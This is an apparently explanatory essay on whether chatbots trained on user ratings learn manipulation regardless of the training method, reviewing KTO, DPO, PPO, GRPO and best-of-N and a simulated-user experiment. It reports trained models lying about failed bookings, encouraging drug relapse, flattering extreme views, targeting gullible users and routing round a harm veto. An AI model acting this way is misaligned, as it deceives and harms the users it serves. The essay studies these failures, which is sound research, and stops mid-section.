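# Does manipulation learned from user feedback depend on the optimisation method?

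## Background: what it means to optimise for user feedback, and the methods that do it

Optimising a language model for user feedback means adjusting it so that its users rate its answers more highly. Users may give a reply a thumbs up or down, or choose between two replies. These ratings can reward an answer for being useful, but also for flattering the user or hiding a failure the user cannot see, so a model that learns from them may come to flatter and mislead. The question here is how much that outcome depends on the ratings and how much on the optimisation method.

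### From pre-training to ratings

A large language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text, mostly from the web. The pre-trained model does little except continue text. When asked for the capital of France, for example, it may respond with similar questions about other countries (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers then use instruction fine-tuning, which continues the token-prediction training on examples of questions with good answers, so that the model learns to answer. Next comes preference fine-tuning, in which the model learns from judgements of whole answers, such as "this one is better than that one" or "this one is good". From this stage on, it helps to think of the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. Training moves probability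 from some answers to others.

Paid annotators have usually supplied the judgments. They follow detailed written instructions, typically compare two answers side by side, and mark their preference on a scale. Training often uses only which answer they preferred, not by how much. Collecting these judgments is expensive. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a data vendor that lasts about six weeks and costs about $500,000.

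User feedback is free for the provider and keeps arriving for as long as people use the product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give two more reasons for the growing interest in it: satisfying users serves companies' commercial goals, and individual ratings would let a model adapt to individual tastes. Some training methods cannot use a thumbs up directly, because it rates a single answer without comparing it to another answer to the same prompt.

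Users also have a stake in the exchange they rate, because they asked for something they wanted, and sometimes they wanted to hear that they were right. Annotators often have no such stake and apply someone else's guidelines. Lambert mentions an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the danger of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). With user feedback, the same person always does both. The difference is one of degree, though, since annotators have blind spots too, and Williams and colleagues expect any feedback to be at least somewhat exploitable.

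They call this exploitation feedback gaming, which means getting positive feedback by means that do not serve the person who gives it. For example, a customer asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking system returns an error that he cannot see. He will be annoyed and press thumbs down if the chatbot admits the error, but he will press thumbs up if it tells him the flight is booked, because he gives his rating well before he gets to the airport and can discover the lie. A procedure that assumes the ratings are accurate will treat the lie as the better answer.

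A gameable user is one who can be led to give positive feedback to a harmful or false answer. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why users might be gameable. People like to have their views confirmed, and they rate answers immediately, while the harm may come later. They also don't see or understand everything the system does, which is why practically every customer is gameable in the booking case. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. Other weaknesses vary more between users. For example, some people in distress want to hear hard truths and others want approval, so they give the same reply opposite ratings.

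### The shared objective

Most of the methods below descend from one objective, or approximate it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, and $y$ is the policy $\pi$'s answer to it. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of that answer, for instance 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the average score the policy earns. The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, frozen for comparison. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new policy has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when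 the two policies agree, and it grows fast when the new policy often gives answers that the starting model hardly ever gave. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its start and means less optimisation pressure.

The penalty is there because the starting model is already fluent and broadly competent, and unrestrained pursuit of a score can wreck that. The objective has an exact solution:

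$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the booking chatbot starts out lying about the error in 1% of cases and admitting it in the other 99%, with a reward of 1 for the lie and 0 for the admission. At $\beta=1$ the best policy lies 2.7% of the time. At $\beta=0.2$ it lies 60% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ more than 99%. The ratings are identical in all three cases.

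The usual set-up treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, so its horizon (how many steps of feedback count towards the credit for an answer) is a single step. Unless the designers extend the horizon, what the user says three messages later does not affect the credit for the first reply.

The other feature is the source of $r$. During training the model may produce far more answers than people could rate, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts the score a person would give. With paired judgements, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then fit the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A reward model can be wrong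 about people, and a policy trained against it for too long ends up with answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not. This is called over-optimisation, and Lambert regards it as unavoidable in principle. Feedback gaming is different because it does not require an error in the reward model. The customer with no ticket did press thumbs up, so a perfect reward model would predict that rating.

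### The methods

An online method repeatedly scores new answers from the model being trained and updates the model on them. An offline method trains the model on a fixed set of judged answers, which may come from an earlier version of the model or from a different model. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because developers can run an offline method, release the new model to users, collect new ratings and run the method again.

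Rejection fine-tuning is the simplest way to train on scores. For each prompt, the model writes $N$ answers, often 10 to 30 or more, and a reward model or some other judge scores them. The developer keeps the best answer and trains the model to imitate it with the ordinary next-token loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}}\mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's trainable weights. Expert iteration repeats this cycle, sampling each round from the model produced by the last. The loss contains no KL term, so the number of rounds and the size of the training steps limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Instead of keeping the best answer to each prompt, the developer can keep the best answers in the whole pool. If some users give praise more easily than others, selecting from the whole pool fills the training set with answers to those users.

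KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, suits ratings that come singly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each answer in the data carries one label, desirable or undesirable, and training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

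The quantity $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measures how much more likely the answer is under the current model $\pi_\theta$ than under the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models. A thumbs-up answer counts as a gain only if its likelihood has risen by more than the model's general drift. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (with $\lambda_y$ whichever of them applies) let the developer balance the two kinds of label, for example when complaints outnumber praise ten to one. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, an example far from the reference point hardly changes the model. A larger $\beta$ makes $\sigma$ flatten closer to the reference point, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that in practice it works much like the KL weight. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling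 new answers from the model, which is slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The original method is offline. Williams and colleagues repeat it in rounds, each time gathering conversations with the latest model, labelling them with the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and running KTO.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt. It rests on a piece of algebra. Solve the formula for $\pi^*$ above for the reward, and the result is $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley–Terry model and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model:

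$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big],\qquad \Delta_\theta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as in KTO, so $\Delta_\theta$ measures how much more log-probability the preferred answer has gained since the start of training than the rejected one. Training widens that gap, pushing hardest on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. The loss does not require the preferred answer to become more likely. Often both answers lose probability, the rejected one more, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody judged. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says that its practical effect is not well understood. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) averages the log-probability of an answer over its tokens, where DPO sums it, so length matters less. It also drops the reference model, so nothing in the loss explicitly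 ties the model to its starting point. Neither DPO nor SimPO can use single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings directly, but a developer with several rated answers to one prompt can pair a high-rated one with a low-rated one.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the classic online method. The current model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and a further network, the value function, estimates at each token what score to expect. The surplus over that expectation is the advantage $A_t$: positive if things went better than expected from that token on, negative if worse. PPO then maximises

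$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the version of the model that wrote the batch. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, once a good token has become 20% likelier than in that version, the formula stops pushing it up. The clip restrains one update only. The next batch comes from the updated model and the allowance starts afresh, so over many batches a token can travel a long way. Restraint over the whole run comes from the KL penalty, which PPO usually subtracts from the reward token by token.

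Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps the clipped formula and drops the value function. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In GRPO, all tokens of an answer share the same advantage. The KL penalty usually enters as a separate term in the loss, though many systems that train models to reason omit it. If one answer in a group of eight gets a thumbs up and the rest a thumbs down, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight get the same rating, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the ratings. GRPO needs a number for each answer, which can come from a reward model, a user or an automatic check.

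Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. The system draws $N$ answers to a prompt $x$ and shows the user only the answer $y_j$ with the highest score $r(x,y_j)$. Since users cannot rate answers they have not seen, the scores have to come from a reward model or another automatic judge. A larger $N$ optimises more strongly for the score. Selection can make any answer at most $N$ times as frequent as before, so it cannot show an answer that the model never writes.

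| Method | Online or offline | Explicit reward model | Badly rated answers | What limits drift | Weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | One round of fresh samples, then offline | Usual; direct ratings also work | Discarded | Training length and step size | Yes |
| Expert iteration | Online from round to round | Usual; direct ratings also work | Discarded | Number of rounds, step size | Yes |
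| KTO | Offline; online from round to round if repeated | None | Made less likely | $\beta$ and the reference point | Yes |
| DPO | Offline | None | Serve as the rejected half of a pair | $\beta$, relative to the starting model | Yes |
| SimPO | Offline | None | Serve as the rejected half of a pair | No reference model; training length and step size | Yes |
| PPO | Online | Yes | Made less likely, if below expectation | KL penalty; clipping of each update | Yes |
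| GRPO | Online | Optional; any score works | Made less likely, if below the group's average | KL penalty (often off); clipping of each update | Yes |
| Best-of-N | Fresh samples at every request, no training | Yes, or another automatic judge | Never shown | The size of $N$ | No |

### Three questions in place of one

"Does the method matter?" runs together three things that can come apart.

User feedback rewards manipulation for a given prompt if manipulative answers score higher on average than honest ones. Whether they do depends on the raters and what they can see, and one could check this without training a model. Manipulative answers may score higher with one kind of user but not with another, and a policy can treat the two differently if the prompt reveals which kind of user it is answering.

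An online method can reinforce only the answers that the model produces during training. Suppose that, for some prompt, the starting model tells a highly rated lie once in a million answers. With a reward gap of 1 between the lie and the other answers, and $\beta=0.05$, the exact solution of the shared objective is to lie more than 99% of the time. Yet a run that samples 100,000 answers to that prompt has only about a one-in-ten chance of producing the lie even once. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation from any method because its root cause is imperfect feedback, but they also say that gaming is "not a given" even where every user is gameable, because their starting model has had safety training and their procedure finds better-rated answers only by random sampling. With an offline method, the policy can learn manipulative answers it has never produced itself if the data already contain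 them with good ratings, perhaps from another model.

The strength of the learned manipulation depends on $\beta$, $N$ and the number of rounds. In the booking example, changing $\beta$ alone raised the rate of lies from 2.7% to over 99%. The form of the manipulation is harder to predict from the ratings. After a failed booking, a chatbot could claim success, talk the customer out of the trip, or ask for his seat preference as if nothing had happened. Users may rate all of these higher than admitting the error, and about equally with one another. Which one the model learns then depends on how likely each was before training and on how the method uses bad ratings. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the replies that users rated highly. DPO can also lower the probability of the honest admission, and some of that probability may shift to evasions that no user has ever rated.

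## The original experiment: KTO and expert iteration on simulated users

Williams and colleagues released their experiment as a preprint in November 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained a chat model on ratings from simulated users, and it learned to encourage drug relapses, lie about bookings and praise Stalin. Nearly all of these results come from iterated KTO, but Williams and colleagues expect other methods to produce the same results, partly because of some early runs with expert iteration.

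### Four settings where honesty scores badly

The chatbot in the main runs is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It had already had safety training, and before the experiment it behaved well almost everywhere. It had to deal with four kinds of user:

- In therapy-talk, the user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. The chatbot also sees a "memory" of the user, with age, job, history and character traits.
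- In booking-assistance, the user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, and the booking tool always fails.
- In action-advice, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication, and asks for advice.
- In political-questions, the user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that give away a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right outlook.

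Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. No run used the same opening twice, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising a reply to one user.

A second language model plays the user who rates the replies. This is again Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in action-advice, where Williams and colleagues found it too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The rater reads the conversation and scores the latest reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The final score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater assigns to each, so replies can differ by small amounts, such as 4.3 versus 4.4.

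The raters' instructions contain the weakness that the chatbot later exploits. In the overspending version of therapy-talk, the rater is told that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The booking rater's prompt includes the sentence "The user doesn't like errors", and the political rater is told that the user prefers answers in line with their ideology. In action-advice the reward is less direct. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go through with the risky act, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. Users who go through with it report that it felt wonderful, and a happy user tends to rate the next reply higher, so the chatbot gets more reward by talking users into the act.

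So the experiment's design settles the first of the three questions, whether the feedback rewards manipulation. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool never to work and for risky acts always to turn out well. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and they do not estimate how often it would in the real world. The experiment tests whether training will lead a well-behaved model to give the answers that get higher ratings.

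In booking-assistance, the chatbot's instructions forbid it to give ticket details that did not come from a successful tool call. They also tell it that the user cannot see error messages and will not know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. A model that lies about the booking therefore breaks an explicit rule, but it does not have to infer that the lie would go unnoticed.

### The training loop

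Each round of iterated KTO has the same steps:

1. The current model holds one conversation from each of a fresh set of openings, 160 per environment in most runs.
2. The rater scores every reply, and the scores within a conversation are combined into one number.
3. The researchers rank the conversations. The top sixteenth count as thumbs up, the bottom sixteenth count as thumbs down, and the rest drop out. From 160 conversations that leaves ten good ones and ten bad ones.
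4. Every chatbot reply in a selected conversation becomes a training example, together with the conversation up to that point, and takes the label of the whole conversation. The model goes through these examples once with the KTO loss, at $\beta=0.1$.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

Training continues until the average rating stops rising. The researchers then evaluate the version with the highest rating, because they assume a company would pick that one too.

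The thumbs in the third step are relative, because they come from ranking replies against each other. Williams and colleagues had wanted the rater model to give thumbs directly, but models were very bad at following instructions to give them only occasionally. With ranking, every round has ten winners even if all 160 users were unhappy. A reply only slightly more indulgent than the others can win, so the model can move towards indulgence in small steps. Real users who disliked every honest reply would press thumbs down each time, and there would be no winners to learn from.

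Each opening also produces only one conversation, so a conversation may come out on top merely because that user was easy to please.

In the two-turn settings, the fourth step gives both replies the label of the whole conversation, so the advice to go ahead and gamble gets credit for the good mood that follows. The appendices describe the conversation's score both as the sum of its ratings and as their average. The difference would matter if users can leave early, because only a sum would reward keeping them talking. The scores reported for two-turn conversations stay below ten, which fits the average.

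Selection like this can work fast. Suppose the booking chatbot lies in 1% of conversations and every lie outscores every honest reply. A round of 160 conversations would then contain 1.6 lies on average, all of them among the ten winners. If the next model copied the winners exactly, it would lie about 16% of the time. The following round would contain about 26 lies, enough to fill all ten winning places, and the model after that would lie in every conversation. If the starting rate were 0.1%, however, the first round would have only a 15% chance of containing a lie. KTO does not copy the winners exactly, so these figures only show how quickly lying could spread once it appears in a round.

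### What the chatbot learned

To the surprise of Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. The average ratings, on the scale from 1 to 10, give an idea of how much there was to gain:

| Setting | Openings | Turns | Rating before training | Rating after training in that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk, tested on gameable users | 76,800 (half of them for non-gameable users) | 1 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
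| Booking-assistance | 12,800 | 2 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 25,600 | 2 | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 12,800 | 1 | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The therapy chatbot learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. In one conversation, a chef who has survived an overdose writes that a food critic is coming and that a small hit of heroin might help him cook. The chatbot calls this a great idea. In another, it tells a pharmacist with a lottery addiction how to take medicine from the pharmacy and sell it without anyone noticing.

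In booking-assistance, the model mostly learned to claim that the booking had gone through when the tool had failed. It also cast doubt on whether the user should book, or kept asking for details as if the failure hadn't happened.

The action-advice chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. It told a transplant patient tired of the side effects of an immunosuppressant that missing one dose surely wouldn't make a huge difference. Harm in this environment is measured by how often users go through with the risky act, and that rate rose greatly. In the political-questions environment, the model tended to agree with the user from the start of training, and by the end it agreed with even the most extreme views.

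Some of this behaviour carried over to settings the model had not trained in. The model trained only on action-advice started to lie about bookings, which raised its score in booking-assistance from 2.91 before training to 7.68. The model trained to please therapy users scored 9.56 in political-questions, almost as high as the model trained in that setting. But the model trained on booking-assistance scored slightly lower with gameable therapy users than the untrained model did (3.87 against 4.30). The ratings in one setting therefore do not fully determine how the model will behave in another.

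Williams and colleagues also tried to stop the harm while keeping the user ratings. They first mixed standard safety data into each round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on public tests. In the therapy model trained with safety data, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion fell from 12% before training to 4%, although the model still encouraged its users' bad habits.

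The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before these reached the training set. In booking-assistance, this stopped the outright lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one conversation, a man asks about a weekend pass for a film festival and wonders if the subtitles will be tiring. The chatbot does not mention the booking error and suggests that he first get used to subtitles with a shorter film. The raters and the KTO loss had not changed, so removing some of the training examples was enough to change the form of the manipulation.

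The veto failed differently in therapy-talk, where it caught most of the harmful conversations but the model became harmful anyway. In their forum post about the experiment, Williams and colleagues report that the share of vetoed conversations eventually reached almost 100%. They think the model became harmful because mildly indulgent replies kept scoring higher than firmer ones in the remaining data, and the model extrapolated from the difference. If they are right, a training set with no harmful examples can still teach a model to be harmful, as long as it consistently ranks the slightly worse reply above the slightly better one.

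Asking the trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, which it had never done in training, did not help much either. The therapy model's reasoning usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the model was given notes on the user stating that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, and it still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 samples. Williams and colleagues call such justifications "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), but they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

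### When only 2% of users are gameable

Probably not all users of a chatbot therapist want encouragement to drink or steal, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in therapy-talk. Gameable users rated a reply highly if it supported the bad habit, and the others rated it highly if it argued against the habit. The memory described gameable users as trusting and dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent, which gave a clue to each user's type.

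When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat gameable and non-gameable users differently. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who send the same message about his temper and differ only in their listed character traits. The model offers the independent Mateo help with the causes of his anger, but tells the trusting Mateo that his staff are weak and that he should yell at them more often.

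The ratings show why a model would learn to treat gameable users differently from others. Training with only gameable users lowered the average rating from other users from 6.79 to 1.42. Training with 2% gameable users raised the average from both groups, from 4.30 to 6.50 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. A model that can tell the groups apart can therefore get higher ratings from both.

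According to the forum post, the share of gameable users in the training data made almost no difference to how much the chatbot harmed them. Williams and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of these users matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its data being about Paris. However, gameable users' ratings rose by only 2.2 points for the model trained with 2% gameable users, about half the 4.3-point rise for the model trained only on gameable users. The two results can both be true because the harm measure counts how many conversations cross a threshold, while the rating also reflects how well each reply pleases the user.

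The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, Williams and colleagues replaced the character traits with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target the gullible one. They suspect that the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful, so it tried harmful replies less often. If so, the wording of the prompt changed how soon the method produced manipulation, even though the feedback rewarded it equally.

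When the clues were very faint or the openings were identical, the model could only distinguish gameable users from others by their second message, and it made mistakes. About 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

### Expert iteration, which learns only from the winners

Williams and colleagues first used expert iteration, in a version modelled on one Denison and colleagues had used to study reward tampering. It samples, scores and ranks conversations exactly as the KTO loop does, but trains the model only on the top ones. They report similar results with both methods, but switched to KTO because expert iteration "seemed to lead to slower and less reliable convergence".

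This is the only direct comparison of methods in the experiment, and the paper reports it in about one sentence, without harm rates, the number of runs, or the settings in which they took place. "Similar" could mean that both methods produced the same kinds of lies at the same rate, or only that both produced some lies. The two methods are also closely related. They explore in the same way, select the top-ranked examples by the same rule, and use the same simulated users, whose preferences are written into their prompts. They differ in how they treat the bottom sixteenth and in the loss. If the simulated ratings or the ranking rule made manipulation unusually easy to learn, both methods would be affected.

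Even so, the statement of author contributions lists the use of KTO instead of expert iteration among the ideas that were "very important for the strength of the paper's empirical results". Unlike expert iteration, KTO gave the model bad examples to move away from, including honest replies that had annoyed the user.

The choice between KTO and expert iteration could matter most when gameable users are rare. Before training, honest replies averaged 4.30 with gameable users and 6.79 with the others. The published algorithm ranks all conversations together, so with 2% gameable users, most of their conversations would probably start out in the bottom sixteenth. They could then make up as much as a third of the thumbs-down examples, and a model trained with KTO would learn from the first round that gameable users rate honest replies poorly. Expert iteration would discard those conversations, so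 the model would learn nothing about gameable users until an indulgent reply to one of them scored higher than the best honest replies to everybody else. This is an inference from the averages, and it would fail if the researchers in practice ranked the two groups separately. Running expert iteration on the 2% population would be a much harder test of method-independence than the early runs, but Williams and colleagues report no such run.

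The veto result raises a similar doubt. In therapy-talk, the model's behaviour became much more extreme than the mild examples that the filter let through. KTO trains on the contrast between good and bad replies, which can keep pushing the model in the same direction past the examples themselves. Expert iteration imitates only the good replies, so the model might stay closer to them, although repeated rounds could still move it a long way. Nobody has compared the two methods in this setting.

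### The claim that the method does not matter

Williams and colleagues write that "one should expect emergent manipulation to be method-agnostic", because they see its root cause in imperfect feedback. They regard KTO as a placeholder for stronger future methods, which they predict would make manipulation more effective, especially if those methods explore better. In their forum post, they are a little more cautious and call their results "mostly agnostic to the technique". Commenters on the post asked about evaluations and how strongly to word the findings, but didn't ask about the algorithm.

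Part of this claim is hard to dispute. If users rate a lie above an honest answer, any method that trains a model towards higher-rated answers gives it an incentive to lie. The formal version of that argument does not depend on this experiment. The early runs with expert iteration give only weak support for the stronger claim that every method will produce the lie. Williams and colleagues do not claim that all methods produce equally strong manipulation, and they predict that better optimisers produce more of it. "Method-agnostic" therefore refers to the source of the incentive, and the amount of manipulation could still differ greatly between methods.

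Williams and colleagues blame the feedback in one part of the paper, but in the introduction they seem to blame the optimisation. There they locate the core of the problem in "the fundamental nature of RL optimization", because a system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward by any means possible.

The two statements fit together if "RL optimization" means maximising a score in general, by KTO, expert iteration or anything else. Manipulation then needs both optimisation and flawed ratings, because bad ratings cannot make a model manipulative unless someone trains on them, and even strong optimisation would produce no feedback gaming if the ratings always favoured the answer that served the user best. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User\* Feedback*, mentions both, saying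 that training to maximise positive feedback gives a system reason to seek that feedback whether or not its actions deserve it. In a talk about the project, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll likewise ties the incentive to optimising human feedback and to users who can be tricked into giving it.

The phrase about influencing the source of the reward fits less well. A chatbot that claims to have booked a table exploits what the user cannot see, and does not need to change the user. Williams and colleagues make this distinction in an appendix, where they explain that they use the term "feedback gaming" because they would reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people. Changing someone now to get better ratings later raises a reply's reward only if those later ratings count towards it. They do in action-advice, which has a two-turn lookahead, but not in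 the one-turn settings. Bad ratings alone are therefore not enough for the introduction's broader claim, which also depends on the horizon.

The practical response also depends on which ingredient one calls the root cause. Someone who blames the feedback will look for better raters or show users the tool's error messages, while someone who blames the optimisation might raise $\beta$, stop training earlier, or refuse to train on user ratings at all. Williams and colleagues lean towards the last option, saying they do not advocate optimising for user feedback.

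### Other models and longer conversations

In the first of two further sets of runs, Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). Harmful behaviour rose significantly in these too, and the researchers take the results as a lower bound because they tuned the settings less carefully. The results make it unlikely that the main findings are specific to one Llama model. But the Gemma runs used the same KTO loop, so they don't show whether another method would produce the same behaviour.

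The second set of experiments tested a longer horizon, with conversations of up to ten turns. Some earlier theoretical work had suggested that manipulation would be worst when a system optimises for rewards far in the future. Training became unstable, and the models did not become significantly more harmful than with one or two turns. Williams and colleagues concluded that their multi-step version of KTO was not a good enough optimiser, and they still expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

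That explanation may well be right. A single label for a ten-turn conversation gives every reply the same credit, including replies that made no difference, and this could easily make training go wrong. But if the explanation is right, the method can determine whether a model finds the manipulation that the feedback rewards. The prediction about stronger optimisers is also hard to test with runs like these, because more harm at ten turns would have supported it, while the absence of more harm is taken only as a sign that the optimiser failed. A proper test would need a method that trains stably over ten turns, with the same users and ratings.

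## Why any method that favours higher-scored answers should amplify what the feedback rewards

When Williams and colleagues trace manipulation to imperfect feedback and expect it from every method, they rely on three premises:

1. For some prompts, a harmful answer scores higher than the honest ones.
2. The method makes higher-scored answers more likely.
3. The starting model sometimes gives the harmful answer.

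If all three are true, optimisation should make the harmful answer more common, whatever the algorithm. This is hard to dispute for the single highest-scored answer to a prompt. It is less certain for a whole kind of behaviour, such as flattery, because users may love some flattering answers and dislike others.

In a simple made-up example, a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers to a certain prompt. Every flattering answer scores 0.8 and every honest one 0.5.

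- KL-penalised training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{(0.8-0.5)/0.1}\approx 20$. The odds go from 1:9 to about 20:9, so the chatbot now flatters 69% of the time.
- Best-of-16 shows an honest answer only if all sixteen samples are honest, which happens with probability $0.9^{16}$, or 19%. Users see flattery the other 81% of the time.
- Expert iteration that keeps the top sixteenth of a large pool keeps 6.25% of the answers. Since 10% of them flatter, flattery fills every place. A model that copies the selected answers perfectly flatters 100% of the time after one round.

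The order of the three results means little, because it depends on the settings. At $\beta=0.05$, KL-penalised training would give 98%, and best-of-4 would give only 34%. Whatever the settings, though, KL-penalised training responds to the size of the score gap, while best-of-N and top-sixteenth selection use only the order of the scores. If flattery scored 0.51 instead of 0.80, KL-penalised training at $\beta=0.1$ would raise it only from 10% to 11%, but the other two figures would not change. Those two methods can therefore amplify flattery even when the raters' preference for it is tiny, provided the preference is consistent and not hidden by noise in the ratings.

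### The formal version

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn the argument into theorems. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer $y$ flatters and 0 if it does not. Their Theorem 1 compares the exact solution $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective with the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

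Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL weight, so their $\beta$ grows with optimisation pressure. The formulas here use the KL weight.

The left side is the change in the rate of flattery. The covariance on the right is positive if the starting model's flattering answers have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other answers. To prove the equation, note that $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so the new rate of flattery is the average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting model, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives the right side. The same proof works if $g$ marks another behaviour, such as lies about bookings.

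When every answer either flatters or doesn't, the result takes a simpler form:

$$\text{new odds of flattery}=\frac{p_1}{p_0}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the starting shares of flattering and honest answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ within each group. In the illustration above, the starting odds were 1/9 and the multiplier was 20.

For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result, Theorem 3:

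$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

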